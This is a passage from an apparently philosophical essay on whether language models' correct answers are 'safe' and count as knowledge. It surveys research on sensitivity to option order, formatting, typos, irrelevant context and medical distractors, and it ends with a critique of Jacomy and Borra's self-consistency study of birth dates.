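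If the four rotations are nearby, between about 3% and 25% of GPT-4.1 mini's correct MMLU answers were unsafe on the strict version of the definition. The model changed its choice on 20.3% of the questions, and it answered 18.2% wrongly in their original order. Even if it changed its choice on every question it first got wrong, it must have first got the remaining 2.1% right. At most, it first got all 20.3% right. Questions with "all of the above" can't explain most of the changes, since they make up only 6.8% of the sample.

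Some of the changes may not be caused by order. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even with sampling switched off, and Hanna and Feng did not repeat each rotation to check for this. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text. It sends the original order six times and compares the resulting changes with those from six different orders. Tests of order need a control like this because the definition of safety holds random sampling fixed.

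### Close calls between two options

Later evidence supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports tests of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with the answer options rotated. More accurate models changed their answers far less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 98% of the time across four rotations can have changed its choice on at most 8% of the questions. Each of those questions contributes at least one wrong answer out of four. But the pattern also held where this limit had no effect.

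Within a benchmark, the answers that changed when the options were reordered were mostly those for which the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. If we compare a question on which the model changed its answer with one on which it didn't, the first has the smaller difference in probability about 85% of the time. This makes it more plausible that reordering tests something relevant to knowledge, because the answers it shows to be unsafe tend to be ones that the model barely preferred to an alternative, and there are other reasons to consider such an answer a guess.

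Rotating four options covers only 4 of their 24 orders, so it can show that an answer is unsafe but not that it is safe. The questions in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had 20 options, which have more than two quintillion orders, too many to test. A single shuffle changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options each model had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively. A preference for certain positions can't explain those changes, because the serious candidates didn't move.

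The best reasoning models of 2025 were much less sensitive to option order. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once in the original order and once with the five options shuffled. Shuffling affected between 0.5% and 6.2% of the questions for the larger models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25–30% for two small models. Five options have 120 orders and Ku tried only one alternative, so the share of unsafe answers may be higher. The larger models also answered at least 92% of the questions correctly, so few questions could reveal a preference for a position. *Bits or permutations?* describes a study by Tamba that tested four commercial models on every order and could detect such a preference only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

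Order also interacts with wording. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reworded questions that a model had answered correctly in all four rotations. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one rotation, 28 did so in exactly one, and none did so in all four. A test with one rotation would have caught about nine of the 32 on average. An answer can therefore pass separate tests of order and paraphrase and still be unsafe when both change at once. Anyone who counts each change as nearby must also decide whether combinations count. On the ordering by ease they often do, since a different author would probably have chosen different words and a different order.

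### Formatting

The best-known figure for formatting also comes from models that are now long out of date. In a 2024 paper, Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differed only in things like separators, capital letters and spacing, as Sadrieh (2026) recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. This is the largest gap they found, so it is a poor guide to typical differences.

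Prompt format can still make a large difference. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a legal yes-or-no task where about half the correct answers are yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time with the benchmark's standard format, which includes worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. It must have changed its answer on at least 53% of the questions.

If the standard and simpler prompts are neighbours, almost every correct "no" to the simpler prompt is unsafe, because the model hardly ever says no to the standard one. A correct "yes" to the standard prompt is safe on this pair whenever the simpler prompt also gets a yes, even though the model would have said yes to almost anything. A broken calculator that labels every number prime passes the safety test for the same reason. One could deny that the prompts are neighbours, since worked examples supply information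 as well as a layout.

In *AcuityBench* (2026), models judged how urgent clinical cases were, in a question-and-answer format and in a conversational one. On 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85.3% of the time in the first format and 72.7% in the second, so at least 15% of its correct answers in the first became wrong in the second. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash did 7.2 points better in conversation. These were mostly current models in spring 2026, and they disagree about which format is harder. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found the same when it compared prose, tables and other layouts in very long prompts to Claude Sonnet 5 and other models: a layout could be the best for one model and the worst for another. (Some reported effects of formatting are scoring errors. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) traces much of the difference in its own results to whether a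 program could read the answer.)

There may be no general list of bad formats to exclude as abnormal, because a format that leads a model to err on one question may help it on another. In Sadrieh's tests of four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The combination of a template with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average.

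Developers can also reduce the variation by training. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, report that the scores of early versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points when the same questions came with differently phrased instructions. Nvidia then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture in which 75% of the prompts had varied instructions, and the variation fell by about half. If a test uses the same kinds of variation as the training, a good result shows that answers are safe in that neighbourhood, but a differently chosen neighbourhood might still contain many errors.

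### Brittlebench

The broadest of these experiments is Brittlebench, from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, which they revised in October 2026, count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. They apply four kinds of change:

- **Word-level changes:** typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces, and the removal of small words such as "of".
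- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- **Paraphrase:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Option order is not among them. GPT-5 examined 2,400 altered questions, and three experts labeled a smaller sample, to check the riskiest word-level changes. GPT-5 found that only five had lost crucial information, for instance because an altered "greater than" no longer expressed the comparison.

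Their criterion is looser than requiring the same question, since it would accept "Where does Australia's parliament meet?" as a version of "What is Australia's capital?" In practice, this matters little for typing errors and added spaces, which don't change a question's meaning if a reader can still make it out.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran GPT-5 in minimal thinking mode, so the results don't describe GPT-5 with its usual reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

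| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions and lost 6.5 points when they contained runs of extra spaces, so at least 8% of its correct answers became wrong. GPT-5 scored 74.0% and lost 9.3 points to typing errors, so at least about 13% of its correct answers became wrong. Padding affected the models very differently. Extra spaces at each end raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.5 points, whereas quotation marks halved Llama 3.1 8B's score.

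For most models, paraphrases did little harm. Human raters nearly always gave these paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5, so the larger drops that Kostić and colleagues found with synonyms may be partly due to synonyms that damaged the questions. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may also make a question easier when it rewords it in more standard language.

By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for typing errors, which produces more errors than even a careless typist would make. When the researchers varied the number of errors for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as errors increased, so one or two errors in a prompt would lower accuracy less than the table suggests. Pairs of changes did more damage, lowering Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

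A single prompt change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these will be swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Still, the result is a problem for measuring closeness by how much a change disturbs models in general, because the same change disturbs some models more than others.

Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. With three of the word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that long reasoning nearly removes the effect of option order. One possible explanation is that a model can overcome a bad order by considering every option in turn, but typing errors damage the text it has to reason from. A model that graded the reasoning rated it slightly lower on altered prompts. The two studies tested different models and different amounts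 of reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some failures on Brittlebench have no bearing on what a model knows. On a programming test, word-level changes to the prompts cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken spacing into their own code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs didn't run even though their logic was often sound.

### Splitting the variance

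Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of prompts on which the model answers item i correctly. If every item has the same number of prompts, then:

> Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part on the right, the item part, is large when the model reliably answers some items correctly and others incorrectly. The second, the prompt part, is large when the model answers the same item correctly on some prompts and incorrectly on others. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Since the researchers ran each prompt once, the prompt part also includes any random variation between runs.

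Suppose there are two items with four prompts each. The model gets item A right on all four prompts and item B right on two.

1. It is right on 6 of 8 prompts, so the total variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.
2. The shares for the two items are 1 and 1/2. They each differ from their average by 1/4, so the item part is 1/16.
3. The prompt part is the average of 0 for item A and 1/4 for item B, which is 1/8, or 2/16.
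4. The prompt share is 2/16 ÷ 3/16 = 2/3.

If we replace one of the prompts for item B that the model got wrong with one that it gets right, the same model makes one error instead of two. The prompt part falls from 8/64 to 6/64, but the item part falls further, from 4/64 to 1/64, so the prompt share rises to 6/7. The table shows the results for other choices of prompts for item B.

| Item B right on | Item part | Prompt part | Prompt share |
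|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 prompts | 1/64 | 6/64 | 6/7 |
| 2 of 4 prompts | 4/64 | 8/64 | 2/3 |
| 1 of 4 prompts | 9/64 | 6/64 | 2/5 |
| 0 of 4 prompts | 16/64 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the model appears less brittle as the prompts get harder. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the chosen changes, and say that a harsher set would automatically increase the prompt part. The last two rows show that a harsher set can also decrease the prompt part, because a model that fails on every prompt is perfectly consistent.

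The score doesn't track safety either. If the model answered item B correctly on the user's prompt, that answer is unsafe in each of the first three rows, even though the prompt share ranges from 2/5 to 6/7. The split is a reasonable way to compare models on a fixed set of prompts. But someone must choose that set first, so we can't use the result to determine which prompts are nearby.

### What is trivial for a reader

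A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small misspelling can replace one common token with several rare ones, so one could argue that the misspelled prompt is not close to the original for the model, even though it looks close to us. Similarly, a person who knows the capital of Australia may answer wrongly if asked over a crackling phone line, and we don't conclude that they never knew it.

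Measurements of distance give this argument some support. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in several ways and measured how far each rewriting moved the prompt's embedding. Typing errors and irregular spacing moved it furthest, by 0.36 on average, and hedges such as "roughly" moved it least, by 0.07. Many readers would reverse this ranking, because they can ignore a typing error but a hedge may change the instruction's meaning. However, in the embeddings that Romanou and colleagues used, the altered prompts were very near the originals, with an average similarity of 0.96. So even if we wanted to judge nearness from the model's point of view, we would first have to decide how to measure it.

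The phone line comparison is also weaker than it looks, because someone who can't hear a question usually says so instead of giving a false answer. Someone who mishears "Australia" as "Austria" and says "Vienna" has a true belief about a different country. A model could make a similar mistake with "What is the capital of Austrlia?", where the misspelt name is one letter away from both countries. If it replied that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it would have misread the question but said something true, whereas saying that Vienna is the capital of Australia would be false. Brittlebench's multiple-choice scores record only the chosen letter, so they can't distinguish a misreading from a false answer. Asking the model to restate the question before answering would help.

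If the model understood the question and still gives a false answer, the error counts against it even though unfamiliar tokens explain it, for the same reason that internal distance was a poor measure of closeness. Romanou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering users, who expect the same answer whether or not they make a typing error and don't care how the model divides up the text.

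Not every change that a reader would ignore is close, since users could make some of these changes much more easily than others. Almost anyone could transpose two letters, but hardly anyone would type five quotation marks at each end of a question. Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 21.6 points from the added quotation marks is therefore little evidence about the safety of its answers to people who type their own questions. Such changes may be close when software assembles the prompt, because a program that wraps each question in quotation marks or line breaks does so every time.

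## Experiments with irrelevant context

Besides a question, a prompt can contain a pasted document, a mention of the user's job or twenty earlier messages. The user could often have asked the same question without any of this. There are at least five kinds of added text, shown here with the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Inert padding | Three hundred blank lines |
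| True but irrelevant facts | "Sydney has a famous opera house." |
| Details about the user | "I'm a nurse and I've just moved house." |
| Earlier conversation | Ten messages about a pasta recipe |
| Misleading evidence | "My geography teacher says it's Sydney." |

The answer is Canberra in every case. The first four additions give no reason to think otherwise, so the main doubt about them is how easily the user could have sent them. The teacher's word does give a weak reason. A model that answers "Sydney" because of it may have used a different method from the one it uses on the bare question, in which case its error wouldn't count.

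### Padding

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of other text between the information in each problem and the question about it. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Inserting 30,000 tokens of blank space instead also lowered MMLU scores, by 1 point for GPT-4o, 3.9 for Gemini and 67.6 for Claude 3.5.

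Some of these failures may not be false answers. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model is told that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and correctly gives x3 as 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it restates all three facts but concludes that it can't determine x3. This is a bad mistake, but the model gives no value for x3, so the reply doesn't make its original answer unsafe.

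Ordinary text did almost no harm to a simpler task. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B found it at least 96% of the time, even in 32,000 tokens. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's score by 1.6 points, but the same amount of blank space lowered it by 23.1, so the model got wrong at least 39% of the questions it had answered correctly without the added space. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also reports broadly similar success rates when filler sentences more than doubled the length of each item.

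Du and colleagues' other main evidence comes from masking, which stops the model from reading the filler but keeps the filler's positions in place. Accuracy fell here too. Liu replies that masking creates long gaps of a kind that never occur in training. In the river task at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was masked but didn't fall when it was visible. The dispute hardly matters for our purposes, because no user can send a prompt with masked words.

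By ease, a few lines of neutral text are close, and thousands of spaces usually aren't unless software inserts them.

### Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

Much of the early work on irrelevant facts used school math problems. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues found that a single irrelevant sentence substantially lowered accuracy, even on problems the models had solved without it, as *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) recounts. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that one added clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still test models by adding irrelevant text to problems.

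In one standard problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, making $18. Suppose we add that five of the eggs are slightly smaller than the others. She still makes $18, but a model that subtracts the five small eggs will answer $8.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested whether such clauses do harm because of their content. They wrote two versions of each problem, matched in length, one with a plausible but irrelevant clause and the other with a neutral clause containing the same numbers. They then studied 346 problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved with the neutral clause but got wrong with the distracting one. Copying the model's internal state from the neutral version into the distracting one restored the right answer in the early layers, but hardly ever from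 layer 36 of 80 onwards. Other tests suggested that the model has selected which operations to perform by that layer. In these cases it had apparently selected the wrong ones, and the length of the prompt can't explain why.

Reasoning models have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 11 sets of tasks, adding a random document, a random chat or a "hard negative". A hard negative is text that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On GPQA's difficult science questions, a random document lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.4% to 72.0%. A hard negative lowered it to 69.8%, so a random document was enough to cause most of the loss on this test. On competition mathematics, the model lost only 6.4 points with a random document and 4.5 with a hard negative.

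### Jokes and relatives in medical questions

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one sentence to each question from a bank of American medical licensing questions. The sentence contained a medical term from one of the wrong options, used either as a joke or to describe someone other than the patient. Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model. Proprietary models lost about 4% on average and general open models nearly 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models, were among the most robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

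In one question, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that a novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o described the joke as "a direct clue" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that such a virus doesn't typically cause these infections. This approach is sensible in an exam, since examiners seldom add a sentence for no reason, but it is a poor way to read a patient's notes.

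In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful distractor sentences. For each type of distractor, a model wrote eight candidates for every wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly drew that model away from the right answer. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the resulting questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer. Nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points.

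These distractors lowered accuracy far more than ordinary ones. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 77.5% without distractors, 70.0% with those of Vishwanath and colleagues, and 57.0% with the selected ones. At least 10% of its correct answers are therefore unsafe if the neighbourhood contains the ordinary distractors, and at least 26% if it contains the selected ones. Both sets leave the question's meaning unchanged, so meaning gives no reason to prefer one. The reason to prefer the ordinary distractors is that they could more easily occur. A patient might well mention an aunt's health, but would have to be very unlucky to pick the most damaging of two dozen possible remarks.

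### What patients reveal about themselves

Patients' messages also contain information about who the patients are and how they write. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered such messages in nine ways and asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The changes included swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the tone more hesitant or colourful, and adding typos or extra spaces. On average, the models' advice changed about 7–9% more often than with unaltered messages. Colourful language had a larger effect (12.9 points) than extra spaces (6.4). It also raised by 5.9 points the rate at which models wrongly advised less care.

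Not all nine changes produce nearby prompts. Swapping the gender gives a question about a different patient, so an error there isn't a false answer to the original question, even though the researchers had excluded conditions such as ovarian cancer. A woman could not easily have been a man, but she could easily have left her gender out, and removing it shifted the advice by 7.4 points. The same holds for other personal details, such as the education, housing and religion that *Robust or Suggestible?* adds to questions about drug safety. The nearby prompt is the one that doesn't mention them. Colourful language is close too, since a patient who writes calmly on Monday may write "wow, it really hurts" on Tuesday. Hesitant language is harder to classify, because "I think I maybe have chest pain" reports a less certain symptom. (Brittlebench's added personas and emotional phrases were changes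 of the same general kind.)

Advice can also change without becoming false. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to four models and 36 medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. The students' advice changed less than the models' when gender or tone changed, but more when a summary written by a model replaced the original case. The students often disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.2 to 0.4), so many of these questions may have no settled answer, in which case safety doesn't apply to them.

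### Earlier conversation

If closeness is judged by how easily a change could happen, earlier conversation may be the closest addition of all, because the user only has to type the question into a chat that is already open. Lee and colleagues simulated this with random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across all 11 sets of tasks fell from 77.8 to 62.5 after a random chat and to 70.8 after a random document. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower after a random document (54.1) than after a random chat (59.4).

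These averages overstate the effect on factual questions. They are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight, and some of Gemini's largest losses came on tasks such as using software tools to serve retail customers (from 74.8 to 40.0). On the three sets of questions that it had to answer from supplied or retrieved documents, it lost at most 2.4 points. But accuracy on GPQA fell to 72.0%, the same as with a random document, so an unrelated chat can still make a model miss questions that it would otherwise get right.

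A conversation may also contain the model's own previous answer. *Same Facts, Different Updates* had models divide medical resources between two patients, then added a sentence about the patients and asked again, with or without the first reply in view. The added sentence is relevant to the decision, so the second prompt is a new question. If the question were unchanged, a model that repeated "Canberra" because it had just said so would be relying partly on its earlier answer.

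### Misleading evidence and method

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" from what it learned in training, but answers "Sydney" when the user adds that a geography teacher said so. The second answer relies on testimony, which may be a different method, as checking the faulty weather app would have been for Lizzie. Similarly, a person can know the capital even if reading a forged encyclopedia would change their mind. The model's error may therefore show only that it would use a worse method if the user supplied one.

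The obvious reply is that knowledge should survive weak evidence. An encyclopedia is a strong source, but in one of Hong and colleagues' cases the added sentence says only that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. It makes Llama 3.1 8B choose "teardrop cells" instead of the correct answer, "smudge cells". Nobody who could read the clinical findings properly would change their answer because of that sentence. And if a model used a new method whenever it relied on an added sentence, no distractor could ever show that an answer was unsafe. The more easily distractors changed a model's answers, the fewer of its errors would count, which is also the problem with Broncano-Berrocal's rule.

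Cases where the remark happens to help count even more strongly against the idea that every change of evidence is a change of method. When the added sentence pointed to the correct option, the four models that Hong and colleagues examined averaged 78.5% accuracy. Average accuracy was 65.0% when the researchers stopped the models from attending to that sentence, so at least 17% of the correct answers depended on it. Those answers were clearly lucky. Yet if "following the remark" were the method, an error without the remark would involve a different method, so the lucky answers would count as safe.

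A model can rely on something new and still be using the same method. A better test is whether someone using the original method well would also have changed their answer. A careful doctor would ignore the parrot, so a model misled by it has used the same method badly. But she may well revise a diagnosis after reading a laboratory report that she doesn't know belongs to another patient. If a model follows the same report, that doesn't show that its earlier answer was unsafe. The geography teacher is a borderline case, although most people who had learned the capital properly would probably stick to Canberra.

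This test requires judging how strong the evidence is, which reliabilists hoped to avoid, and it will leave some cases undecided. But the alternatives, excusing every distractor or denying knowledge to anyone a good forgery could fool, both seem worse.

Evidence from inside the models gives the reply some support. Qu and Gomes identified 297 attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the text, through which the distracting clause affected the plan. When they switched these heads off, the model solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads elsewhere. The model therefore goes wrong through parts it also needs to succeed, which on Lyons's account of processes is a reason to think it uses one method in both cases. Hong and colleagues examined answers that a distractor had turned from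 right to wrong. In 78–93% of these, the model's internal representations marked the distractor as the sentence that fitted the case worst, so the information needed to resist it was available. In the parrot example, the model even labelled the distractor a red herring in its written reasoning before using it as a clue.

Some additions go beyond misleading evidence and leave the question without a single right answer. Liu's models found the river's code 97–100% of the time in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens where no other sentence gave a code for the river, but only 25–52% of the time where at least one did. However, a prompt that gives the code as 4821 in one place and 7350 in another doesn't belong in the neighbourhood, because a model that answers "7350" has chosen between two equally good sources.

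Lee and colleagues' hard negatives raise the same difficulty. They cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, where a model has to combine information from several documents. An extra document that looks like a source may be good enough evidence to mislead a careful reader, so we would have to inspect the documents before counting these errors. (Lee and colleagues also blame random text for Gemini's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, but their own results attribute that fall to hard negatives. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%.)

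### Radiology with and without sources

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these situations directly in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. They use "safety" to mean avoiding harm, which is unrelated to whether an answer could easily have been false. A lucky guess is harmless, and a wrong answer counts as a high-risk error only if acting on it could plausibly hurt a patient.

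| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean evidence and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

The clean evidence was a short explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer. Wind and colleagues call the third condition "conflict evidence", but it contains that whole explanation plus one sentence that distracts from or partly conflicts with it. The second and third conditions are therefore close, and at least 1.7% of the correct answers with clean evidence are unsafe if the third condition is in the neighbourhood. That share is small, but high-risk errors rose by about a third.

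Neither is close to the first condition in the relevant sense, because both lack the clinician's explanation, which lets the model read off the answer instead of relying on what it learned in training. Mistakes the model makes without the explanation therefore don't undermine the answers it gives with it, just as a person's wrong guess doesn't undermine the answer they then look up.

The last three conditions draw on the same reference site, Radiopaedia. They are close to one another for a system that searches before it answers, since the search could easily have returned more or fewer passages, but all three are remote for someone asking a model with no search tool. As with the prompt templates, many answers can change even when the averages are similar.

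### One sentence or ten pages

If a prompt with one irrelevant sentence added is still close to the original, it is hard to say how many more would make it distant, since we could reach ten pages by adding one sentence at a time. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varied the number of irrelevant statements in mathematical problems and found that errors rose roughly as a power law, faster for problems with more steps. Because the rise is smooth, it doesn't show where prompts stop being close.

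Liu proposes that a context's real size is the number of statements that compete with the one the model needs. This may predict errors well, but it doesn't set a limit on which prompts count as nearby. Measuring competition by how much attention each statement draws would have the same fault as measuring closeness by internal distance. If we measured competition by content, we would mostly separate irrelevant text from misleading evidence, and ten irrelevant pages would still contain no competitors.

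Only ease is left to set the limit, so, as with the pasted lease, the limit depends on what the user is doing and how often people send long prompts. Ease also applies to where the added text goes. Someone who pastes in a lease will put it before or after their question, but is unlikely to insert it between the facts of a mathematics problem and the request to solve it, where Du and colleagues put their padding. But they found a similar drop when the facts came immediately before the question, so the odd placement can't fully explain it.

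A person who names the wrong capital while a child is shouting may still know the right one, and we expect them to correct themselves when the room is quiet. For a model, the distraction stays in the prompt while it works on the answer, and Lee and colleagues found that when prompts contained distractors, the models became less accurate as they reasoned longer.

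## Studies that infer knowledge from stable answers

Most experiments on prompt variation only record how often a model's answers change. A few researchers also conclude that the model did or didn't know something. Jacomy and Borra (2024) do this most explicitly in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*. GPT-4 gave the right date of birth for Steve Jobs on 32 versions of one prompt, and they conclude from this that it knew the date.

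### Thirty-two prompts for a birth date

Jacomy and Borra chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists of people from Portland, Oregon, and of French, Japanese and Ethiopian people. Half were women, and some were much more famous than others. The basic prompt was a sentence for the model to finish: "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date [name] was born is". The researchers could make or leave out each of five edits:

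- "exact" for "precise";
- "day" for "date";
- "birth date of [name]" for "date [name] was born";
- the format at the end of the sentence instead of the beginning;
- a small first letter.

Five independent two-way choices give 2⁵ = 32 prompts per person. The researchers sent them all to seven models, two of them in two settings each, for a total of nine model settings and 36,864 queries. They turned random sampling off, or as low as each model allowed.

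A program then extracted a date from each reply and ignored replies without one. If s₁ is the share of the dates that agree on one answer, s₂ the share that agree on another, and so on, then:

> self-consistency = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

This is the chance that two dates picked at random (possibly the same one twice) are identical. It is 100% if all the dates agree, about 94% if 31 of 32 do, and 50% if they split evenly between two answers.

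GPT-4 had the highest average score, 70.5%. It was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all its answers about a person agreed. Models were generally more consistent about famous people, with a correlation of 0.72 between average consistency and the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views.

These figures let us estimate how many of GPT-4's correct answers were unsafe. The smallest group that gives 90.8% is 59 right out of 65, so GPT-4 was consistently right about at least 59 of the 128 people, or 46%. If it gave a date on nearly every prompt, at most about 8 of the 54 percentage points of correct answers came from people about whom it also gave a false date. So no more than about 15% of its correct answers were unsafe on this neighbourhood. GPT-4 often contradicted itself, but mostly about people whose birth dates it got wrong.

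### From consistency to knowledge

Jacomy and Borra start from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. They count whatever a model asserts as a belief, which is also the working assumption here. Since it is very hard to tell from a model's internals whether it is justified, they look for a justification in its behaviour. Their argument about Jobs is roughly this:

1. GPT-4's answer, 24 February 1955, is true.
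2. GPT-4 asserted it.
3. GPT-4 gave the same answer on all 32 prompts, which is enough to rule out epistemic luck, meaning that it was not right by accident.
4. So GPT-4 knows when Jobs was born.

They also argue that if a model is not self-consistent, its correct answers are just lucky. They mention safety as one proposed remedy for luck without applying it, but their test is in effect a test of strict safety, with the 32 prompts as the neighbourhood.

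The argument from inconsistency to luck is the stronger of the two. Someone who typed "precise" could easily have typed "exact", and if the model gives a false date in response to the second prompt, it has answered the same question falsely. A safety theorist who tolerates a few errors might still credit a model with knowledge if 31 of its 32 answers were right, but that is a dispute about how strict the safety condition should be.

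Even then, the model may know something less exact. Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT five times when the singer Jon Micah Sumrall was born, starting a new chat each time. It gave five dates between October 1977 and May 1980. According to Wikipedia he was born on 13 October 1980, so every answer was wrong, but none by more than three years. ChatGPT may have known that he was born between 1975 and 1985. (The wording was the same each time, so these differences came from random sampling, which the definition of safety holds fixed.)

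Inferring knowledge from consistent answers requires a much wider neighbourhood of prompts than 32 edits of one sentence. All 32 prompts ask for the date in the same format, and 16 of them differ from the other 16 only in the first letter. The set omits "When was Steve Jobs born?", which a user could have typed at least as easily, and includes no prompts with a pasted document or an earlier conversation. Unlike many later experiments, the design tests every combination of its five edits, so it can catch errors that no single edit causes. Even so, GPT-4 might well have failed on the Jobs question with a larger set of prompts.

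Widening the neighbourhood would still leave the problem of consistent mistakes. GPT-4 was perfectly consistent but wrong about at least six people. These cases don't directly refute the argument, because its first step requires the answer to be true, but they show that GPT-4 can repeat a date for reasons that have little to do with whether the date is right.

The problem is worse for Falcon-7B, a small open model, which was perfectly consistent about 20 people but right about only one of them. By the four steps above, Falcon knows that person's birth date. But a model can repeat a date consistently without knowing whether it is right, so getting the same answer across 32 prompt variations doesn't show knowledge. Falcon may have learned something about that person in training, since a random date would almost never be right. In that case, though, the evidence is the improbability of guessing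 an exact date, and consistency adds little to it. With a yes-or-no question even that evidence disappears, because a model that always says yes is perfectly consistent and often right.

Some of the perfect scores may also be based on very few answers. The program found no date in 98.8% of the replies from Flan-T5, an older Google model, which leaves about 49 dates for all 128 people. Flan-T5 still got a perfect score for four people, though it never gave a correct date. Studies that report such a score should therefore also report how many prompts the model answered.

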